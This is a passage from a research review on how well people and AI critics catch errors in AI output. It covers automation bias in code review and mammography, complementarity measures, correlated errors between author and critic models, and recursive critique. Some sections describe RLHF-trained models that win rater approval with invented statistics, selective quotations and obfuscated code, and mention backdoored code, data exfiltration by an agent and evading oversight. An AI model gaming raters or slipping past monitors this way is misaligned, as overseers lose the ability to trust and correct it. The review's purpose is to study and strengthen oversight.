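Two papers from 2026 still cite Tufano and colleagues' trial for the effect of automated reviews on the people who use them. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* calls it counterproductive to start from an AI review. That overstates the result, since reviewers who did so found no more of the inserted issues, but not fewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a test of code review agents published in October, uses the trial to warn against trusting such reviews too much. It also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. Records of developers acting on comments are evidence only about the critic's complaints, and can't show what the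 developers would have found in the lines without comments.

Reliance may also change as people gain experience with a tool, which a single session can't show. Some evidence comes from code written by AI agents, though it concerns trust in the model that wrote the code, not in a critic. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the accepted agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true if more changes get a reviewer while each reviewer becomes less careful. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such trends can reverse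 under equally defensible ways of counting, for example depending on whether the person who started the agent counts as a reviewer.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

The clearest test of whether people trust a critic's silence comes from breast screening. Computer-aided detection software marks places on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, that might show signs of cancer. A trained reader, often a radiologist, then decides whether to recall the woman for further examination. Like a critic that quotes passages without commenting on them, the software shows where to look but doesn't explain why.

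In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) followed up a British trial that had used 50 readers and 180 cases. In that trial, the software made no significant difference on average, but it missed only about 16 cancers, too few to study how readers behaved when it failed. The researchers therefore put together 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Of the 30 cancers, the software had marked the right place in only 10, only other places in 11, and nothing in nine.

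Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged these cases with the software's marks. They recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the marks.

| Cases | Number | Correct with marks | Correct without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, right place marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only other places marked | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
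| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |
| No cancer | 30 | 90% | 86% |

Unlike the trials with critics, this study compares readers with and without the software's marks on cancers the software missed. Of those 20 cancers, readers with the marks recalled about 39% and readers without them 57%. Both groups saw the same images, so the cancers can't have been harder for one group. The nine cancers with no marks account for about half of the gap between 52% and 68%, although they were less than a third of the cancers.

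Some of the missed cancers were probably invisible. Six experienced readers re-examined the images knowing where the cancers were, and the researchers used their answers to exclude six cancers as undetectable. Readers with the software recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%.

The researchers had told the readers to examine each image in the usual way before looking at the marks. Alberdi and colleagues suggest two reasons this didn't protect them. Readers may have searched less carefully because they expected the software to alert them. Or they may have noticed something suspicious, seen that the software had not marked it, and decided that it was harmless. Code reviewers could likewise drop a doubt about a line because the critic has not complained about it. Either behavior would lower s, but an instruction to search more thoroughly would help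 only with the first.

Relying on the software's silence led readers to dismiss some real cancers, but it also saved some women without cancer from an unnecessary recall. When the software marked nothing on an image without cancer, readers who saw its output were right 94% of the time, compared with 88% for readers who didn't. In the original trial, readers who had been unsure about a healthy case also tended to move towards the right decision when they saw it with the software.

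The readers' trust was also more reasonable than the results suggest. The software had missed roughly a third of the cancers in the original trial but missed two-thirds in the new set, and nobody told the readers about the change. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the original trial because fewer were distracting.

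The two groups of readers were not assigned at random, and half of the women in the set had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The effect may therefore be a different size in clinics. Alberdi and colleagues also note that readers in tests may adjust their judgments to how many cancers they expect, although this can't easily explain a difference between two groups who saw the same cases.

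Researchers have also found harm from the software's marks in routine screening. Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes* describes a study of more than 429,000 mammograms by Joshua Fenton and colleagues. After clinics introduced such software, radiologists became worse at recognising healthy women as healthy, and the number of biopsies rose by 20%. The product in Alberdi and colleagues' study placed about two marks on the average case. Very few women who attend screening have cancer, so nearly all marks at that rate are false, and a radiologist who acts on even a small share of them will send many healthy women for further tests.

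## Whether assisted reviewers still correct the AI when it is wrong

In Alberdi and colleagues' mammography study, readers who saw the software's marks fell furthest behind those who didn't on the cancers the software had missed. An average over all cases can hide such a loss. To look for it in people who judge AI output, two studies from 2026 scored them separately on items an AI model got right and items it got wrong.

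### Complementarity and how to measure it

Complementarity means that a human and an AI do better together than either does alone. This is a stricter test than beating the unaided human. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI help did better on average than people without it, but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone. The combination tended to outperform the human alone when the human was stronger, and to underperform the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

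Shi, Christ and colleagues, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define the quantities needed to study this. For each item, H is 1 if the human's answer is correct and 0 if not, and A is the same for the model. Then

- Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0) is the share of items where the human is right and the model wrong, called the opportunity;
- R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1) is the share where the model is right and the human wrong, called the risk.

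Let Ω be the share of items that only the human gets right, and R the share that only the model gets right. Someone who always knew whether to believe the human or the model would be right on Pr(A = 1) + Ω of the items, where Pr(A = 1) is the model's accuracy. They would beat the better of the two by the smaller of Ω and R. If Ω is zero, the human is never right when the model is wrong, so adding the human's answers can't help.

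Two further measures give human accuracy on each group of items:

- q₁ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 1), accuracy where the model is right;
- q₀ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 0), accuracy where the model is wrong.

Suppose a model judges whether 100 programs are acceptable and is right about 60 of them. One reviewer judges the same programs alone and an equally skilled one judges them with the model's help:

| | Alone | With help |
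|---|---|---|
| Correct where the model is right (60 programs) | 42 | 50 |
| Correct where the model is wrong (40 programs) | 16 | 8 |
| Correct in total | 58 | 58 |
| Correct if someone always picked the right source | 76 | 68 |

The reviewers with and without help are both 58% accurate, but the one with help corrects half as many of the model's mistakes. That reviewer is right 83% of the time when the model is right (q₁) and 20% of the time when it is wrong (q₀), compared with 70% and 40% for the reviewer without help. A reviewer who always copied the model would score higher, at 60%, without correcting anything. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches the model's mistakes.

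Some fall in q₀ is hard to avoid. Anyone who gives weight to advice without being able to tell good advice from bad will do better where it is right and worse where it is wrong. The effect on average accuracy is

Pr(A = 1) × (change in q₁) + Pr(A = 0) × (change in q₀),

which in the example is 0.6 × 13.3 − 0.4 × 20 = 0.

These measures compare different people, so they can't show whether a particular person gave up a correct answer. To find that out, researchers ask each person for an answer, show them the advice and ask again. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses this design and calculates relative self-reliance, the share of unhelpful advice that a person doesn't follow. *EduPanel* (2026) compares experts' ratings of teaching videos before and after they saw an AI's ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. The experts revised 17% of their ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it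 was wrong, so the AI's ratings had little influence in either case.

### What people and models each get right alone

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 people recruited through Prolific, a site for online studies. Three raters judged each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The items come from eight data sets. In some, raters decide whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive, or which of two replies a user preferred. Others test facts, reasoning or knowledge of different cultures. The team looked for data sets on which a model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model leaves little to correct.

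Without help, the raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, and Sonnet was right and the raters were wrong on 15.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it would have given 78.0%.

If the raters and Sonnet had made their mistakes independently, the raters would have corrected Sonnet on about 22% of the items (0.625 × 0.347) instead of 12.7%, but hard items are often hard for both. Even so, unaided raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did on seven of the eight data sets, although Gemini was more accurate overall. A less accurate judge can do this if fewer of its mistakes are on the items Sonnet gets wrong.

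### Two kinds of help and what happened to the corrections

In one condition, Sonnet wrote up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose the final answer. Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence in them, so that raters would not simply choose Sonnet's top answer.

In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks and answered each several times. If its answers to a subtask mostly agreed, the rater saw the answer filled in and could edit it. The rater answered the remaining subtasks. Gemini then split up whatever was still unresolved or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

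| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Change where that model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

In numbers of items, raters with candidate answers gave about 190 more correct answers where Sonnet was right and about 220 fewer where it was wrong. With subtasks, they gave about 290 more where Gemini was right and about 210 fewer where it was wrong. The averages moved by two points or less because these large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

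The averages also differ greatly between data sets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when laws or medical guidance call for treating groups differently. But candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on FACTS, a set of factual questions that usually need a web search. The models could search when they answered FACTS questions themselves but not when they helped the raters, so some of this loss probably came from bad advice on questions the models could have answered with search.

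The results on household robots are the most worrying for safety. Without help, people were much better than Sonnet at refusing dangerous tasks. On detailed tasks, which specified the objects and actions, they correctly refused 48 that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused two that they accepted. Unaided raters wrongly accepted 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans. This rose to 18.8% when raters had candidate answers and 15.1% when they had subtasks. Assisted raters also wrongly refused fewer safe plans, so their overall accuracy on the robot tasks changed little.

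### Correct answers that raters passed over

When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another listed candidate was right, raters seldom picked the right one, though the list should have let them recognise it. Among responses that picked a listed candidate in these cases, only 11% were correct on Liar's Bench (questions about deceptive messages) and 16% on Attune (questions about preferred replies).

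Both sets mostly offer two possible answers, so guessing would have done much better. The low accuracy is partly because these items mislead people too. Published accuracies imply that unaided raters were right on fewer than 30% of the Liar's Bench items that Sonnet got wrong, and on fewer than 40% of those in Attune. But assisted raters did even worse. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet preferred, though the rationales may have revealed it.

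In one item from Liar's Bench, an assistant answered a question about "my demographic trend" for eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information about it. Sonnet's rationale for "not deceptive" stated plainly that the reply was truthful, while its rationale for "deceptive", the correct answer, began "one could argue". All three unaided raters judged the reply deceptive, but two of the three assisted raters chose "not deceptive".

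Subtasks can steer people in a similar way. For one Attune item, raters had to judge which of two replies a user had preferred. The user was worried about how streaming affects writers. The first reply discussed that point, and the second opened with generic reassurance. Gemini's pre-filled answers included judgments that the second reply was more empathetic and better overall. All three assisted raters chose the second reply, while all three unaided raters correctly chose the first. The subtasks looked like careful analysis but mostly restated Gemini's preference. Gemini had pre-filled 96% of the subtasks on the cultural questions. Shi and colleagues chose these two items from those with the largest effects, so the examples show how assistance can steer raters but not how often it does.

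The lost corrections are also hard to recover afterwards. A developer might keep the model's answer unless the rater seems more likely to be right. Shi and colleagues tried such rules in 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and type of rater. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen with hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the model or the rater alone, whichever was better. Raters who worked with subtasks also reported more confidence, so a rule that compares confidence selected their answers more often.

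### How much of the loss the help caused

Shi and colleagues describe their results as observational comparisons, not causal effects. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned people to conditions at random. On the robot tasks, all the unaided judgements came from only 11 people, who made about 175 each. If a few of them were unusually alert to danger, the assisted groups would look worse even if the help had no effect.

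The number of answers per question can also distort such a comparison. At first, each FACTS question had about seven answers in the unaided condition and about three in the assisted conditions. A majority vote is usually more accurate with more votes, and this imbalance alone reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the team removed the extra answers.

Neither a single data set nor the voting rule can explain the main pattern. When Shi and colleagues analyzed individual raters and weighted every data set equally, accuracy where the model was wrong was still 12.6 points lower with candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with subtasks. With both kinds of help, which came from two different models, raters did worse where the model was wrong and better elsewhere. Differences between groups of raters could produce this only if they coincided with the model's mistakes, which is possible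 but less likely than some influence from the help.

Two problems with measurement remain. Shi and colleagues sorted the items by the answer each model gave when working alone, which was not always the advice raters saw. Some reference answers are also doubtful. When the team read one AI agent's transcript, they found that the agent had smuggled out data as the model described, although the reference answer had made it look as if the model's verdict of "suspicious" had misled assisted raters.

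### Questions on which the model was unsure

A developer could save human effort by sending people only the questions on which the AI has little confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested ways to help people with such questions. They had GPT-5-mini answer 20 times each of 1,886 questions about science, long stories, fact-finding and deception by AI assistants. They then picked out the questions on which the model was least confident and kept 122 for the final test. The model was right on 46 of these and wrong on 76.

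One group saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Another group worked on subtasks, and GPT-5-mini combined their responses with its own into a final answer.

| | Unaided | Two candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

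The two candidates raised accuracy by a statistically significant 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as overreliance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

This result is milder than Shi and colleagues' because people's accuracy on the AI's errors did not fall. One likely reason is that the second candidate was sometimes correct. The evidence for the asymmetry is also weaker than the two significance tests suggest. The gains differ by about 12 points, but the published intervals imply that the difference could be anywhere from roughly −2 to 26 points.

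Subtasks did not show the same asymmetry, but they did not significantly improve accuracy in either group. Xu and colleagues suggest that participants avoided overreliance because they answered subtasks without seeing the model's answers. However, they describe an interface that displayed the model's proposed answer with each subtask.

The questions about deception suggest another explanation. All 17 were answered incorrectly with subtasks, because the model divided up the topic of the conversation rather than the decision the rater had to make. In one example, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

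The AI alone had been right on 14 of those 17 questions, so they lowered the average for the group where it was right. Without those 17, the published figures imply that subtasks raised accuracy by somewhere between 7 and 16 points where the AI was right and between 1 and 5 points where it was wrong. Subtasks may therefore have had much the same asymmetry as candidate answers on the remaining questions.

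### What this implies for critics

Neither study tested critiques. The help in both studies supplied answers that a rater could adopt without reading the material. A reviewer can often check a critic's complaint against the work, which should make the critic's mistakes easier to resist, at least for someone with the time and skill. Most raters in both studies were not specialists in the questions they judged.

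Some results are encouraging. Xu and colleagues read through individual questions and found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easy, for example by giving the rater a specific idea to look for in a long story. In a few conversations with deceptive assistants, the AI critic flagged behaviour that people would otherwise have dismissed as harmless, and they reconsidered it. In Worledge and colleagues' trial on debt cases, the assistant quoted the relevant passages, and students caught most of its mistakes. They followed some wrong recommendations, but the benefit of following correct ones outweighed the harm.

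A critique could still persuade people of a false complaint by giving a plausible reason for it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved results beyond what either the people or the AI achieved alone. Adding explanations did not improve results further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

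When a critic misses an error, it gives the reviewer no argument for accepting the work, whereas raters who let an unsafe plan through in Shi and colleagues' study might have read a rationale for carrying it out. A missing criticism is probably less persuasive than a written argument for the wrong answer, so critics may cause a smaller drop in corrections. But a missing criticism also gives the reviewer nothing to check, and the mammography readers did worse even though they saw no argument.

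Even a reviewer who takes the critic's silence as only modest evidence may give it too much weight. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) points out that formal models of complementarity often assume the human and the AI reach their judgements separately. A reviewer who has read the critique is no longer judging separately. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in theory that AI help can make decisions worse when people treat the AI's signal as independent of their own. For example, if tidy code and a reassuring comment lead both the critic and the reviewer to think a function is safe, the reviewer may count the critic's agreement as confirmation even though it rests on the same evidence.

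Reviewers who share a critique may also reach more similar verdicts, much as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study commented on more similar lines. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Chance could easily explain the narrower spread, since the trial used only one paper and the two groups were made up of different people.

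OpenAI may already have much of the data needed to measure q₀ for a critic. It could sort the natural errors in McAleese and colleagues' experiment by whether CriticGPT had mentioned them, to see whether its omissions led contractors to miss errors they would otherwise have corrected.

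## Errors that the author model and the critic share

A critic may miss the errors its author model tends to make because the two started from the same network, learned from the same text or lack the same information. Two models have correlated errors when they make or miss the same ones more often than their separate error rates would predict.

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors. If they miss exactly the same ones, both miss 30% and the second checker adds nothing. Between these cases, with ρ as the correlation between their misses,

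share missed by both = 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

A correlation of 0.4 lets 17.4% of errors past both checkers, almost twice as many as independence would.

### How often models' errors coincide

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

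A critic is unlikely to flag a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overrated weaker models because it passed wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A critic weaker than the author model could therefore make false complaints on questions that the author model gets right and the critic would get wrong.

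Using a critic from another company may help less than expected. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjustment for accuracy. The published regression implies a 13.5-point difference in this rate between two average models and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. On the second leaderboard, however, a shared company or architecture mattered more than accuracy.

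Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for agreement that follows from accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, subtracts this expected agreement:

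k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option. A value of zero still means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

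Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions seemed to explain little of the rise. In a separate test, nine AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. The researchers warn that people may defer more to AI overseers just as those overseers become more likely to share the mistakes they are looking for.

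These are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and a critic can do more than answer the question again. It can run a program and find a fault in code that it might have written itself. Still, newer measurements on other tasks also find a large overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives one way to express it:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the worth of ten other judges at about 3.5. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74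 to 0.82, far above the 0.1 to 0.3 usual among human forecasters.

How often two models make the same error can depend heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examines hard science questions that at least one of two models answered wrongly. Across four example pairs, both models gave the same wrong answer to between 2% and 47% of these questions.

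The most direct evidence on errors that author models and critics share comes from *Verification Mirage* (2026), in which six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's. The difference remained after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers in general accepted each model's errors.

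### Adding a second critic

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model finds errors that the author model misses. Reviewers checked 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 inserted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written the originals. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may simply reflect that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

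The findings of different models also overlapped less. When Claude reviewed the same work twice, 52% of the errors found in at least one review were found in both. For two different models, the figure was between 37% and 46%. However, the errors were inserted, so the experiment can't show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes. The experiment was also small, and Song could not confirm that the records of Claude's reviews were unedited. GitHub reports a smaller gain from pairing two models, which raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%.

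More models do not necessarily bring much more. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, studied AI agents that look up test results and order drugs in a simulated hospital records system. Ghafouri started from 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one clinical error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped blood test. Six AI judges assessed the faulty copies and the originals separately. Their score was

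Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n,

where n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ the number in which the judge flagged only the faulty run, and b₀₁ the number in which it flagged only the correct one. A judge that flags everything scores zero. One that flags only the faulty run in 84 of 100 pairs and only the correct run in 3 scores 0.81.

The two best judges each scored 0.81, and combining all six raised the score only to about 0.85. Ghafouri attributes the small gain to overlap between the judges' errors. Voting reduced detection of one type of error, in which an agent misreported a value from the records. The judges noticed 49% of these errors on average, but a majority noticed only 35%.

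Adding a different kind of checker, a program with fixed rules, helped more. The program alone detected only 71% of the errors and missed every wrong drug or test code. A majority vote of the judges detected 87%, including all the wrong codes, and the two methods together detected 97%. But Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct runs, so this test could not show whether the program raises false alarms.

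The judges' results also depended on how much of the agent's information they could see. Access to the hospital system's actual responses greatly improved their scores. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve their scores overall and lowered the score on misreported values by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning made the wrong value seem justified. In 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri examined, the judge's explanation mentioned that the value contradicted the record, so a reviewer who read the explanation could have caught the error despite the verdict.

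After accounting for the type of error, Ghafouri found that the judges did not favour agents from their own model family. This doesn't contradict the results on medical images, because the errors in Ghafouri's study were inserted and were not typical of any model family.

### Problems that people raise and AI reviewers miss

The author model and the critic sometimes miss the same things because both lack information about what a project's developers want. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. A rule in such a file might name the command for running tests or forbid changes to a folder. A compiler can't check whether the rule is necessary or still applies, so finding errors in it depends on review.

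People and AI reviewers raised different kinds of problem:

| What the comment is about | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing that the agent needs | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A false statement about the project | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Content with no practical value | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| A rule that perhaps should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Outdated content | 2.8% | 0.2% |
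| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

In one project, for example, a person pointed out that a file described a "public" directory the project did not have. In another, a reviewer questioned whether AI agents should use a certain feature at all.

Yang and colleagues gave three AI reviewers the full projects and checked how many of 1,912 confirmed human concerns they raised. OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, raised 3.9%, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%, close to the 8% or so expected if each raised concerns independently of the others. Yet none caught any of the 38 references to files, commands or practices that had never existed, and together they raised only one of 146 concerns about trivial content. Reviewers with such low recall can report mostly different problems and still miss the same kinds of problems.

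A critic may also list an error as a strength. One instruction file referred to a folder that did not exist, and OpenCode's review listed the folder structure among the file's strengths. A reviewer who relies on that review has more reason to overlook the mistake than if OpenCode had not mentioned the folder structure.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the task, rather than any one model, sets the limit. Their data make this less certain, because 32% of Codex's reviews were very short and barely discussed the instructions, so better prompts or training might help. The test also gave no credit for useful problems that only an AI reviewer raised. But the concerns that the AI reviewers missed were not mainly trivial, because the files' authors acted on 71% of those with a known outcome, compared with 55% of the ones the AI reviewers caught.

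The study includes 139 pull requests with AI-written instruction files that both a person and an AI had reviewed. In 109 of them, the AI missed at least one concern that the person raised. Without the same figure for files written by people, this doesn't show that AI reviewers are especially likely to miss mistakes made by AI.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critic can be wrong, someone has to check the critic too. One proposal is to have further models assess its critiques, so that a person only has to judge the last step. In recursive reward modelling, an earlier idea of this kind, people train models to help them evaluate parts of a task, then use that help to train models for harder tasks. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, proposed going deeper into a single answer instead. (They are a different team from the Wen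 and colleagues who studied RLHF.)

The premise of recursive critique extends the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A critique is also something a person or model produces, so checking it should be easier than writing it, and the same should hold for each further level of critique. For example, a first critique of a long proof might identify the doubtful step, so that the next critic has to examine only that step.

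To test this, researchers gave 32 graduates five multiple-choice tests of 64 questions each. At the first level, the graduates answered alone. At the second, they read two other people's answers and reasoning, then wrote a critique that gave their own answer. At the third, they also read two such critiques before they answered. More people contribute to an answer at each higher level, so the researchers also calculated the result of a majority vote that used about as much work as the third level.

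| Test | Answer alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, and people usually took less time and felt more confident. But critiques of critiques beat the vote by at most 4 points, which is fewer than three questions. Most of the gain may therefore have come from the extra work behind each answer.

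The researchers then replaced the lower levels with AI output on tests that were too hard for most of the participants. In mathematics, people alone were right 43.8% of the time, and the model Qwen2.5-72B was right 63.3% of the time. People who read two of the model's answers reached 68.8%, and people who also read two of its critiques reached 70.3%. This is encouraging because people were judging answers they could not have produced as reliably themselves. But accuracy fell to 65.6% with a further level of critiques, and it fell at that level in three of the four combinations of test and model.

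Wen, Lou and colleagues also removed every question that the model always got wrong. The model's answers and critiques are most likely to share an error on those questions, so the results can't show whether people would have noticed such errors.

When models did all the critiquing, they almost never corrected shared errors. If both answers were wrong, the smaller model Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer in only 1.1% of its critiques, 1.6% of its critiques of critiques and 1.3% at the level above. If one answer was right and one wrong, it was right 52–56% of the time, close to chance. Current models may choose better, but two matching wrong answers would probably still look like confirmation. Song describes a similar outcome in a pilot study, where later models in a chain could see the earlier conclusions and merely agreed with them.

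A second critic that checks the first critic's complaints is more likely to remove false complaints than to find missed errors. Suppose an answer contains 100 errors, and a critic reports 70 of them along with 20 false complaints. A perfect second critic that reads only the complaints can remove all 20 false ones, but it won't find the 30 errors the first critic missed. To find those, it has to examine the answer itself, as the first critic did, and a second critic from the same model may well miss the same 30. The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which checks whether reported flaws are real, can likewise remove invented flaws without finding the ones the verifier missed.

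### Answers that win approval without being right

Training can also make an author model's errors harder for people to catch. In the RLHF experiments by Wen and colleagues, raters became much more likely to approve wrong answers after training:

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on long texts, reward for that task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions on long texts, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
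| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Carelessness can't explain it either, because raters who checked programs spent slightly longer on those from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

On the reading questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, which made them harder to read. Some of these programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

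Wen and colleagues did not test whether a critic would have helped, though they call for such tests. A critic has some clear advantages over a rater with three or ten minutes. It could search a long text for a quotation and report that it isn't there, or run a program on the large inputs that raters seldom tried. A rater could quickly confirm either complaint. The contractors in Saunders and colleagues' study found more of the deliberately misleading flaws with a critic's help, but those flaws were written by people and did not come from training on human approval.

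A detector that works on deliberate flaws may not work on unintended ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had trained to write such code when triggered, but it did little better than chance on the programs from ordinary RLHF. A critic trained mainly on inserted errors could have the same problem.

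A critic trained on human ratings may also become more convincing without becoming much more accurate. The author model and the critic would then exploit the same weaknesses in the same raters, even if different companies built them.

Training the author model with the critic's help also changes which errors remain. Suppose an author model makes 50 errors of a kind that the reviewer and critic catch 90% of the time, and 50 of a kind they catch 20% of the time. Together they catch 45 + 10 = 55 errors, or 55%. If training on their ratings then cuts the first kind to 10 errors and leaves the second unchanged, they catch 9 + 10 = 19 of the remaining 60, or 32%. The answers have improved, but a test of the critic from before training would greatly overstate the share of errors it still helps catch. If training also rewards the second kind of error, more errors will get through. This can happen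 without any intent to deceive, and a model that deliberately evaded oversight would be even harder to catch.

Rewarding the author model for being correct instead of for winning approval may be a partial remedy. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, the wrong answers of a model rewarded this way misled people far less often. *AdvancedMathBench* applies the same principle to critics by rewarding complaints that match errors experts have marked.

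## Critics for scientific analyses, papers and proofs

A reviewer often can't check a critic's complaint about a scientific analysis just by running the code, as they could if the complaint were that a program opens the wrong file. The code can run without errors and the tables can match the text, yet the conclusion may be wrong because the researcher compared the wrong groups or used data unsuited to the question. To confirm such a complaint, a reviewer may need the original data, knowledge of the field and several hours.

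### An analysis with a flawed control group

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, describe such a case in an analysis by a system of AI agents. The question was whether a Chinese health insurance scheme for rural residents had affected inflammation, as measured by a marker in the blood. The agents compared rural residents, whom the scheme covered, with urban residents as the control group. Their method, difference in differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

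effect = (rural after − rural before) − (urban after − urban before).

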